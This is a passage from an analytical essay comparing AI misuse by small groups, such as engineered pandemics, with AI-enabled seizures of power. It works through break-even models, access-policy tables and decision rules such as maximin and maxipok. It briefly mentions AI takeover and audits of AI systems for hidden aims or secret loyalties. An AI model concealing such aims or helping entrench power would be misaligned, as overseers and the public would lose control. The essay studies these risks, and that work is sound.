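- Abuse: 0.01% × 1 million = 100 expected deaths for each year the regime would rule

The regime would have to last 168 years to match the harm from misuse. If the chance of a seizure of power is 0.1%, it would have to last only about 17 years.

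At a 0.1% chance, the regime would break even by lasting as long as several dictatorships have, but at 0.01% it would have to outlast every totalitarian regime so far. The death rate matters just as much. At a 0.1% chance, a regime that killed 10,000 people a year would have to last 1,680 years to break even.

### How long a regime lasts

The model uses the average length of rule, which can be far longer than the typical length. If a regime has a 95% chance of lasting 20 years and a 5% chance of lasting 3,000, the average is 169 years. That is enough to break even at a 0.01% chance of seizure, even though most such regimes would last only 20 years. Most of the expected harm then comes from the 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. We can't use history to check that 5% because, as 80,000 Hours notes, no oppressive regime has kept itself unchanged for more than a century or so.

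The fall of a regime doesn't always bring freedom, either. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, which uses data on 280 autocratic regimes, reports that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. If every autocracy had an even chance of giving way to another one, a seizure of power would lead on average to two autocracies in a row, and the years of unfree rule would double. Deaths might not double, because the successor may kill far fewer people.

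Multiplying average inputs can also understate the harm, because AI that makes power easier to seize probably makes it easier to keep. For example, there could be two equally likely futures. In one, AI is weak, the yearly chance of a seizure is 0.02%, and the regime lasts 10 years. In the other, AI is strong, the chance is 0.18%, and the regime lasts 100 years. If the regime kills 1 million people a year, multiplying the average chance (0.1%) by the average duration (55 years) gives 55,000 expected deaths. Calculating each future separately gives 2,000 and 180,000 expected deaths, which average 91,000.

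### More attackers and deadlier attacks

In Righetti's model, AI raises the number of people able to carry out an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to the number of capable people would therefore overstate the increase by more than half.

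If the number of capable people rose tenfold again, with no change in how willing they were to misuse AI, deaths from misuse would rise to about 168,000 a year. A regime with a 0.1% yearly chance of seizing power would then have to last 168 years to match that harm. The number of people able to seize power doesn't affect harm as simply, because rivals can stop one another.

Average severity matters just as much. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills on average. Most were between 1 million and 4.5 million, but they dropped to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million when he left out epidemics that kill over 100 million people. A review of twentieth-century influenza pandemics gave a much higher average, about 20 million.

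| Average deaths per attack | Expected deaths a year from misuse | Years of rule to break even, seizure chance 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 4,800 | 5 |
| 1.4 million | 16,800 | 17 |
| 4.5 million | 54,000 | 54 |
| 20 million | 240,000 | 240 |

The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the experts, thought human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths were far less likely than the record of natural epidemics implies. He suggests a virus that could kill so many people may be very hard to design. If so, the lower rows overstate the danger, unless AI removes the difficulty.

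None of these averages includes human extinction. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 780,000 a year, or roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year. Adding these deaths moves the break-even point from 17 years to 27. Using the biological risk experts' forecast of 1% instead would move it to more than 1,000 years. Both forecasts cover pathogens made by states as well as by small groups, so only part of this harm counts as misuse by many actors.

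### A price for lost freedom

So far the model includes only deaths. Surveys give a rough idea of how bad losing political freedom is compared with other losses.

In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) asked people in eight countries to choose between pairs of imaginary societies that differed at random in the respondent's own income, public safety, free elections and other features. The average American would give up free elections only for extra income worth two to three times the national average. In urban China, a quarter to a third of the national average was enough. Countries differed much less in how much people valued income and safety.

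An earlier experiment, *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2023), found that people in Brazil, France and the United States would want their incomes roughly to triple in exchange for giving up democracy. But the incomes on offer ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so that figure is extrapolated far beyond the choices people made. The true figure is probably higher, because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot.

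These prices can be converted into deaths by assuming that a life is worth 100 years of average income, or about $7 million at American incomes, which is within the range Greenblatt used. A year without free elections then counts, for each person, as 2% of a death at the lower American price or 0.25% at the lower Chinese price. In a country of 100 million people, that is equivalent to 2 million or 250,000 deaths a year.

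| Regime in a country of 100 million | Years of rule to break even, seizure chance 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Kills 1 million a year, lost elections ignored | 17 |
| Kills 1 million a year, elections valued as in urban China | 13 |
| Kills 1 million a year, elections valued as in the United States | 6 |
| Kills nobody, elections valued as in urban China | 67 |
| Kills nobody, elections valued as in the United States | 8 |

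At the American exchange rate, a dictatorship that killed nobody would do more harm by ending elections than Soviet-style killing does on its own. This may mean the rate is wrong, but the rate covers only elections and leaves out constant surveillance and the fear of arrest. The Chinese rate is also hard to interpret, because people who have never voted in a free national election may not know what they are giving up. A better survey alone can't settle whose rate should count when the people a regime would rule disagree about it.

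### Discounting and future people

Someone who discounts later harms will worry less about a lasting dictatorship than about an epidemic, which does most of its harm quickly. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a death 100 years from now counts as little more than a third of a death today, and a regime that lasts forever counts as only 100 years of undiscounted rule.

| Yearly discount rate | Years to break even, seizure chance 0.1% | Years to break even, seizure chance 0.01% |
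|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 168 |
| 0.5% | 18 | 367 |
| 1% | 18 | never |
| 3% | 23 | never |
| 5% | 37 | never |

Discounting hardly affects the comparison if the regime would break even after only 17 years, but it can decide the result if most of the harm comes from entrenchment. The average length of rule in the earlier example was 169 years, which a 1% discount rate cuts to the equivalent of about 22 years.

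Economists have a good reason to discount future money, since people will probably be richer and need it less. It is much harder to see why a death should matter less because it comes later. The chance that the regime will fall before it does the harm is a better reason to discount, but the expected years of rule already include that chance, so discounting for it would count it twice.

The answer also depends on how much weight we give people who haven't been born. If we care only about people alive at the time of the seizure, and they die off steadily over 80 years, even a permanent regime counts as only 40 years of rule over all of them. At a 0.01% chance of seizure, misuse would then be the larger risk however long the regime lasted. At 0.1%, the two risks would be equal if the regime lasted about 19 years.

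Counting future people equally raises the stakes on both sides, because extinction would prevent all their lives and a permanent dictatorship could make them much worse. Stephen Clare's estimate for 80,000 Hours implies a 1 in 32,000 chance a year of lasting totalitarianism, about 24 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction by an engineered pathogen. Totalitarianism is then the larger expected loss if it destroys more than about 4% of the future's value. With the biological risk experts' figure for extinction, it would have to be about four times as bad as extinction. 80,000 Hours thinks that being trapped under such a regime could be as bad as extinction or worse. If so, totalitarianism is the larger expected loss on the superforecasters' figure, but on the experts' figure the answer depends on how much worse it is.

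### What a policy changes

Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how a developer releases a model. Public access through the developer's servers has a multiplier of 1, restricted access has one below 1, and open weights can have one above 1. They have no matching multiplier for seizures of power, so both the multipliers and the chances of seizure in the table below are invented. The table assumes a regime that kills 1 million people a year for 30 years.

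| Access | Multiplier | Misuse deaths a year | Chance of seizure | Abuse deaths a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 33,600 | 0.08% | 24,000 | 57,600 |
| Closed model, open to the public | 1 | 16,800 | 0.10% | 30,000 | 46,800 |
| Closed model, vetted users only | 0.3 | 5,040 | 0.14% | 42,000 | 47,040 |

With a closed model that anyone can use, abuse is the larger risk. Opening the weights would still be a mistake on these numbers, because it would prevent 6,000 deaths from abuse but add 16,800 from misuse.

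Public and vetted access are almost tied. If vetting raised the chance of a seizure of power to 0.13% instead of 0.14%, its total would fall to 44,040 and it would be the best of the three options, but nobody can measure that chance so precisely. The multipliers are no more certain, because Anterola and colleagues say their evidence is weakest on how much release conditions matter.

Policies that don't change access to AI are easier to judge. If screening DNA orders halved the risk of misuse, it would save 8,400 expected lives a year. If audits for secret loyalties cut the chance of a seizure of power by a tenth, they would save 3,000. Screening would then be the better target, even though abuse is the larger risk. Audits would save more than screening if they cut the chance by a third. 80,000 Hours concedes that nobody yet knows what works against AI-enabled concentration of power.

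### When one risk changes the other

The calculations so far add the two risks as if neither affected the other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes two errors that can result from treating routes to catastrophe as independent. The total is too low if the routes reinforce each other, and an analyst may count the same danger twice if one cause drives several routes.

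Concentrated power could reduce misuse. In its profile on extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours grants that catastrophic misuse of bioweapons would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, but it gives three replies to this argument.

The strongest reply to the argument for concentrating power is that society has other ways to manage misuse, including regulation, international coordination and better technical safeguards. If these measures prevented two-thirds of the 16,800 deaths, concentrating power could prevent at most the remaining 5,600.

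80,000 Hours also argues that the struggle to concentrate power could be dangerous even if the result were safe, because actors who expect the winner to take everything have more reason to take risks and attack their rivals. This is plausible, but the added danger comes mainly from powerful actors, so the argument isn't evidence that misuse by small groups would increase.

The last reply is that there isn't always a trade-off, because many measures reduce several risks at once. One example offered is auditing AI systems for hidden aims, which works well against coups and AI takeover but would do little to stop a terrorist with a capable open model. The other is sharing AI widely, which could spread power and help defenders without adding to catastrophic misuse if safeguards are good enough. People disagree about whether safeguards can be that good.

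80,000 Hours concludes that it isn't clear whether concentration would make other risks from AI better or worse overall. In the break-even model, a regime that killed 1 million people a year would kill far more people than it saved, even if it prevented all 16,800 deaths from misuse. Preventing misuse could justify concentration only if the people in charge were unlikely to become murderous, or if the attacks they prevented might otherwise kill a large part of humanity.

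Abuse can also increase misuse. If a seizure of power led to civil war, fighters would gain practical skills that a chatbot can't easily teach, such as using weapons under real conditions and getting past defences. Kempkey and colleagues think more wars of this kind would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, though they don't estimate by how much. One of their examples is the growth in drone attacks by Mexican cartels, from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. This is weak evidence that skills spread between wars, because the growth came before reports that people linked to cartels had sought drone training in Ukraine.

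The effect in the other direction may be larger. After an engineered epidemic, a government could claim emergency powers and then keep them. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. *Autocratization by Decree*, another version of the study, puts the figure at 75%. Lührmann and Rooney recognise that an emergency may be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble, in which case some of the erosion would have happened anyway.

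Legal limits on emergency powers may not help much. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* identifies only 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unconstitutional, which suggests that governments can usually gain extra powers without breaking the rules. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because leaders had one more rule to break. Leaders can also gain extra powers without a catastrophe. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government has used emergency powers particularly in states that the opposition governs, and has passed laws that severely restrict civil liberties in the name of fighting terrorism.

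Even a small chance that an epidemic leads to dictatorship matters in the model. If one epidemic in 20 led to a regime that killed 1 million people a year for 30 years, each epidemic would cause an average of 1.5 million further deaths, more than the 1.4 million from the disease. That assumption is pessimistic, since most democratic erosion stops well short of mass murder, and many countries declared emergencies over COVID-19 without becoming dictatorships. Under milder regimes, most of the added harm would be loss of freedom.

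These deaths could count as harm from misuse, because they wouldn't happen without the attack, or as harm from abuse, because a government does the killing. A combined total should include them only once.

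## Decision rules other than expected value

The break-even model compares expected harms, which requires a probability for every outcome. Forecasters disagree about those probabilities, by a factor of 200 or more in Parry and colleagues' survey. If the losses have a heavy enough tail, as in Weitzman's theorem, the expected harm isn't finite. Averages are also most useful to someone who makes many similar choices, such as an insurer, because gains in good years offset losses in bad ones, but a society that falls under a permanent dictatorship has no later chance to offset the loss.

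Effective Altruism Concepts' *Risk and ignorance* describes three responses to uncertain probabilities. We can use our best guesses anyway, work with a range of probabilities, or adopt a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. These approaches can lead to different policies.

### An example with three policies

Suppose a government must choose a policy for a powerful new model. It can let the developer publish the weights (open release), give vetted users the full model and everyone else a restricted one (tiered access), or put the model under a single state project (central control). The table shows invented losses for each policy, depending on which danger turns out to dominate.

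| | Misuse by many dominates | Abuse by a few dominates | Neither dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Tiered access | 12 | 20 | 1 |
| Central control | 2 | 100 | 3 |

A balanced forecast gives these three situations probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80%. A forecast that is more worried about misuse gives them 30%, 1% and 69%. The expected losses are:

| | Balanced forecast | Misuse-heavy forecast |
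|---|---|---|
| Open release | 3 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5 | 9 + 0.05 + 0 = 9.05 |
| Tiered access | 1.2 + 2 + 0.8 = 4.0 | 3.6 + 0.2 + 0.69 = 4.49 |
| Central control | 0.2 + 10 + 2.4 = 12.6 | 0.6 + 1 + 2.07 = 3.67 |

Open release has the lowest expected loss under the balanced forecast, and central control has the lowest under the misuse-heavy one. Central control does much better under the misuse-heavy forecast mainly because the chance that abuse dominates is 1% there instead of 10%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely.

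### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses in the example are 30, 20 and 100, so maximin favours tiered access whatever the forecast. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) credits the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald, but its best-known use is in the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their position in it. He argues that they would choose the principles under which the worst position is best.

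Rawls recommends maximin only for some choices. Pomona College's *The Argument for Rawls's Principles* (2024), a lecture handout, lists three features of a choice that he thinks make maximin rational: people can't estimate the probabilities, they care little about getting more than the minimum they can secure, and they would find the worst outcome of the alternative unacceptable.

The choice about AI fits these conditions only partly. The probabilities are very uncertain, but there is some evidence about them. Many people care a great deal about the possible gains from open models, such as faster medical research. The guaranteed minimum is also much worse than in Rawls's case. His principles secure basic liberties and a decent income for everyone, while tiered access could still lead to a loss of 20, which might represent a dictatorship.

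The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational as a general decision rule. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires the New Yorker to take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the other job would be. Anyone who lived by the rule could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

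The same problem arises with the three policies. If misuse has a 50% chance of dominating and abuse has a one in a million chance, the expected loss is about 2.5 under central control and about 6.5 under tiered access. Maximin still selects tiered access, because it takes no account of how unlikely the loss of 100 is. Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would lead to roughly equally good ones.

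Minimax regret, which *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* credits to the statistician L. J. Savage, also needs no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given situation is its loss minus the smallest loss any available policy would have produced in that situation. The rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

| | Misuse dominates | Abuse dominates | Neither dominates | Maximum regret |
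|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 28 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Tiered access | 10 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Central control | 0 | 95 | 3 | 95 |

Tiered access is also the best policy under minimax regret. One attraction of this rule is that it gives no weight to harm that no policy could prevent. If every policy's worst outcome were a loss of 100 in the same situation, maximin would treat all the policies as equally bad. Under minimax regret, that situation would cause no regret, so the choice would depend on how the policies did in other situations.

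The main objection, which Gray explains in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, is that adding an option can change how two others rank. Suppose the government could also subsidise open release and give everyone cheap computing. This would lose 60 if misuse dominates and nothing if neither danger does. If abuse dominates, the policy would strengthen opponents of the powerful so much that society ends up 15 better off than before. The maximum regret from tiered access then rises from 15 to 35, because the government could have gained 15 instead of losing 20. Open release still has a maximum regret of 28, so it now beats tiered access. The government wouldn't choose the subsidy, which has a maximum regret of 58, but considering it has changed the decision.

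Savage himself lost confidence in rules of this kind. In a later edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, he lists minimax rules among "ill-founded frequentistic devices" and defends the use of personal probabilities (Savage 1972).

Tiered access does well under both rules because its invented losses are moderate in every column. If its loss when abuse dominates were 35 instead of 20, both rules would favour open release. If central control's loss in that situation were 15 instead of 100, both would favour central control. Both rules still require estimates of how bad things could get, which are among the hardest inputs to estimate for both risks.

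### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a middle course between averaging all the outcomes and looking only at the worst. Her rule, described by Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, after multiplying it by a weight. The weight, r(p), depends on the probability p of getting at least that improvement. For three outcomes with utilities u1, u2 and u3, from worst to best, the value is:

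u1 + r(chance of at least u2) × (u2 − u1) + r(chance of u3) × (u3 − u2)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight of improvements that aren't certain. In Buchak's example, someone chooses between a risky start-up with an expected utility of 4.01 and a dull, stable job with an expected utility of 4. With r(p) = p², the start-up's value falls to 3.10 and the job's stays at 4.

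The same calculation works for the three policies if we treat losses as negative utilities. Under the balanced forecast, open release has a worst outcome of −30, a 90% chance of doing at least 25 better, and an 80% chance of doing another 5 better than that. The values are:

- Open release: −30 + 0.9² × 25 + 0.8² × 5 = −6.55
- Tiered access: −20 + 0.9² × 8 + 0.8² × 11 = −6.48
- Central control: −100 + 0.9² × 97 + 0.1² × 1 = −21.42

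Tiered access narrowly wins, but open release would stay ahead with r(p) = p^1.8, a slightly less cautious rule. Under the misuse-heavy forecast, r(p) = p² gives central control −4.84, tiered access −6.92 and open release −15.37, so a moderately cautious person would still accept a 1% chance of losing 100. Tiered access would win only if the exponent were above 10. People who agree on every probability and loss could therefore still disagree about policy because their attitudes to risk differ, and a government has to use one attitude on behalf of everybody.

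Buchak's rule can explain choices that many people find reasonable but that expected utility can't explain. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* describes the best-known case, the Allais paradox, with prizes called Bad, OK and Good. In the usual version, many people prefer getting OK for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of OK, a 10% chance of Good and a 1% chance of Bad. But they also prefer a 10% chance of Good to an 11% chance of OK, when both gambles otherwise give Bad.

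If Bad is worth 0 and OK is worth 1, the first preference requires Good to be worth less than 1.1 and the second requires it to be worth more than 1.1, so no expected-utility maximiser can have both. With r(p) = p², both preferences make sense if Good is worth between 1.21 and 2.99.

Critics argue that such preferences expose people to a sure loss. Someone who holds the gamble would pay a small fee to swap it for the certain prize. Suppose they then learn whether they are in the 89% of cases where both options give OK. If they are, they get OK and have paid one fee for nothing. If they are not, they now choose between OK for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of Good, and if Good is worth 2, they would pay another fee to swap back. Either way, they would have done better to keep the gamble and pay no fees.

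According to Buchak, no argument of this kind shows that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Someone who saw both offers coming could refuse the first, or make the swap and stick to it. Governments find it harder to stick to a plan, because the officials who make one for AI may leave office before their successors see new evidence and want to change it.

### Ambiguity aversion

Buchak's calculations all start from a single forecast. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that many people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think the probability of black is below one third. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think it is above one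 third. They prefer the bets whose odds they know, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits this behaviour. A person works out each option's expected utility under whichever forecast they find credible is least favourable to it, then chooses the option with the highest result. If the balanced and misuse-heavy forecasts are both credible, the highest expected losses are 9.05 for open release, 4.49 for tiered access and 12.6 for central control. Someone following the rule would therefore choose tiered access, although it isn't the best policy under either forecast.

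The choice then depends on whose forecasts count as credible. Suppose the government adds a forecast that gives abuse a 60% chance of dominating and misuse no chance. Under that forecast, the expected loss is 12.4 from tiered access and 3 from open release. Open release now has the lowest maximum expected loss, 9.05, so adding one alarming forecast has changed the policy. If every possible forecast counts as credible, the rule becomes maximin and has the same defects.

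The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks people can always assign probabilities, and calls every rule for doing without them "terrible". A government that took this advice could weight each forecast by how much it trusted the forecaster. With equal weights, the expected losses are about 6.3 for open release, 4.2 for tiered access and 8.1 for central control. Tiered access would have the lowest expected loss for any weight on the balanced forecast between about 9% and 90%. In this example, disagreement about probabilities is not a reason to abandon expected value, since someone who took both forecasts seriously would reach the same policy by averaging them.

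### The value of waiting

A government may not have to make a final choice immediately. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop land when the development could not be undone. If people will learn more about the land's value over time, preserving it for now has an additional benefit, because they can still develop it later. The OECD defines this benefit, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

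Tiered access can be a way to wait. Suppose the government adopts it for a quarter of the period that the losses cover, then makes a permanent choice, and that losses build up evenly over time. Under the balanced forecast, the expected losses are:

- Open release now: 3.5
- Tiered access, then open release because the government has learned nothing: 0.25 × 4.0 + 0.75 × 3.5 = 3.6
- Tiered access, then the best policy because the government has learned which danger dominates: 0.25 × 4.0 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 1.5

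The 0.7 is the expected loss from choosing the best policy in each situation (0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.8 × 0). Waiting raises the expected loss by about 0.1 if it reveals nothing and lowers it by about 2 if it reveals everything, so even a 6% chance of full information would justify the delay. This is still an expected-value calculation. Open release looked best in the earlier table because the table left out the possibility of learning and changing course.

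However, Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result applies to cases where the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Some of the most useful evidence about open models comes from releasing them, as NTIA found. A government that blocked every release might still lack that evidence ten years later. Releasing smaller models first would provide some of it at less risk.

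Waiting also preserves the government's choice only if no one else releases a similar model. If a foreign developer publishes one six months later, the government can no longer keep that capability closed. Tiered access might become irreversible too, if the company that vets users gains enough influence to block later changes.

The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible. Its example is a fishing fleet, which has few other uses once bought. A state project to control AI could be much harder to reverse than that, because the people running it could use the AI to keep it going. The argument for waiting therefore applies to central control as much as to open release.

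### Precaution against both dangers

Many people would say such irreversible risks call for the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds a precursor to the principle in German environmental policy of the 1970s and variations on it in at least 14 international documents.

Versions of the precautionary principle differ a great deal in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle which measures are cost-effective. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that might be harmful.

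Sunstein rejects strong versions like Wingspread's because they forbid every option. Regulating a risk creates other risks, and so does leaving it alone. All three policies in the example have an irreversible worst case:

- Under open release, terrorists could start a pandemic with the help of a model that nobody can recall.
- Under tiered access, a thief could publish the full model, or the few organisations with full access could use it to take power.
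- Under central control, the head of the state project could become a dictator whom nobody can remove.

If the supporters of each policy had to prove it safe, all of them would fail. In practice, each side would probably try to put the burden of proof on the other. Critics of open models would say that publishing the weights is the risky activity, and critics of central control would say the same of giving one group so much power.

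Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people look at only some of the risks. They fear losses from the status quo more than they value equal gains, so people in a country used to open models may see restrictions as the danger, while people used to closed models may see release that way. People also worry most about disasters that come easily to mind. Someone who lost relatives to COVID-19 may more easily imagine an engineered pandemic, and someone who grew up in a police state may more easily imagine a dictator with AI, so they can prefer different policies and each sincerely call theirs the cautious one.

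Appeals to precaution can also be self-interested. Sunstein notes that European farmers have appealed to precaution to hold back American competitors, who are more likely to grow genetically modified crops. Companies that sell closed models could use the same tactic against open ones.

He accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, and wants regulators to look at all the risks of a decision together. This is good advice, but he offers no specific rule to replace the principle, so regulators who followed his advice would still need a way to compare an epidemic with a dictatorship.

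### Maxipok

Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok for people who care about all future generations. Following it means maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Human extinction and a permanent world dictatorship both count as existential catastrophes because either could destroy most of humanity's potential. Maxipok therefore doesn't automatically favour preventing misuse over preventing abuse. Someone who follows it picks the policy with the lowest total probability of existential catastrophe.

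In the example, the result depends on how large a loss has to be to count as existential. If only the loss of 100 counts, maxipok rules out central control but doesn't distinguish between the other two policies. If the loss of 30 also counts, tiered access is the only policy with no risk of existential catastrophe.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the rule with a hypothetical case similar to AI misuse. In this case, small terrorist groups have gained bioweapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that one of them will do so this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable.

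If a future with neither harm is worth 1, the expected value of the future is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. Forming the government gains 0.01 by preventing extinction and loses 0.05 by making the surviving civilisation worse. Someone following maxipok would still form the government, because a 5% loss is not an existential catastrophe.

The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or almost worthless, because there would then be few partial losses like the 5%. Bostrom has suggested that many fairly good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers this and other defences and finds them inadequate. A permanent dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, so the value of their society could lie anywhere between the two extremes.

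A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post in which MacAskill and Assadi (2026) make a similar case, replied that Bostrom never claimed the maxipok rule was always right. On this view, the rule should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other simple rules. That is a fair defence, but partial entrenchment is a common possibility in decisions about access to AI, so a rule that ignores it is likely to go wrong more often there than in decisions about asteroids.

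*Beyond Existential Risk* also recommends clauses that make major international laws lapse unless governments renew them. Such a clause could make central control less dangerous, provided the people in charge hadn't already become powerful enough to ignore it.

### Domination as a wrong in itself

All these rules judge policies by their outcomes. Some philosophers think that ruling people without their consent wrongs them, even if nobody dies and everyone grows rich. Philip Pettit, for example, argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By this standard, a benevolent dictator with an army of robots would wrong every citizen just by having unchecked power.

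Rawls similarly argues that benefits to other people, however large, can't justify taking away anyone's freedom. According to Pomona College, he gives basic liberties priority over any amount of economic gain and doesn't allow a society to give up liberty permanently. A government that accepted this could rule out central control if it would put citizens under a power they couldn't check, and then compare the remaining policies by expected loss. Under the misuse-heavy forecast, it would choose tiered access, with an expected loss of 4.49, even though central control has a lower expected loss of 3.67.

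The limit may also apply to tiered access. A company that can cut off any user without giving a reason has the kind of unchecked power that Pettit objects to, though far less of it than a dictator has. Published rules and a right of appeal would reduce the problem. Open release makes users less dependent on the company, but it could leave them more exposed to attackers.

That exposure matters because victims of terrorism are wronged too. Rawls counts freedom from physical assault as a basic liberty, and he allows restrictions on liberty that strengthen the whole system of liberties everyone shares. Modest limits on access to a dangerous model could pass this test if they protected people from being killed, but a permanent dictatorship could not.

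Defenders of the view might answer that a government has a stronger duty not to dominate its citizens than to stop terrorists from killing them, because the government itself would be doing the dominating. Many ethical theories treat doing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. But protecting people from violence is one of a government's main duties, so the distinction is weaker for a government than for a private person.

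Harsanyi's objection to maximin also applies to giving freedom absolute priority. If no number of deaths could outweigh domination, a government would have to refuse a policy that prevented an otherwise certain pandemic but carried a one-in-a-billion chance of dictatorship. Few people would accept that. A more plausible version gives great weight to preventing domination, without setting a fixed exchange rate between lost freedom and lost lives.

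Such a view may leave some policies impossible to rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses doubts about whether a person must always prefer one of two options or be indifferent between them. Someone could judge that a policy with 10,000 more expected deaths and a slightly lower chance of dictatorship is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the alternative. The example with three policies rules this out because it gives every outcome a single number.
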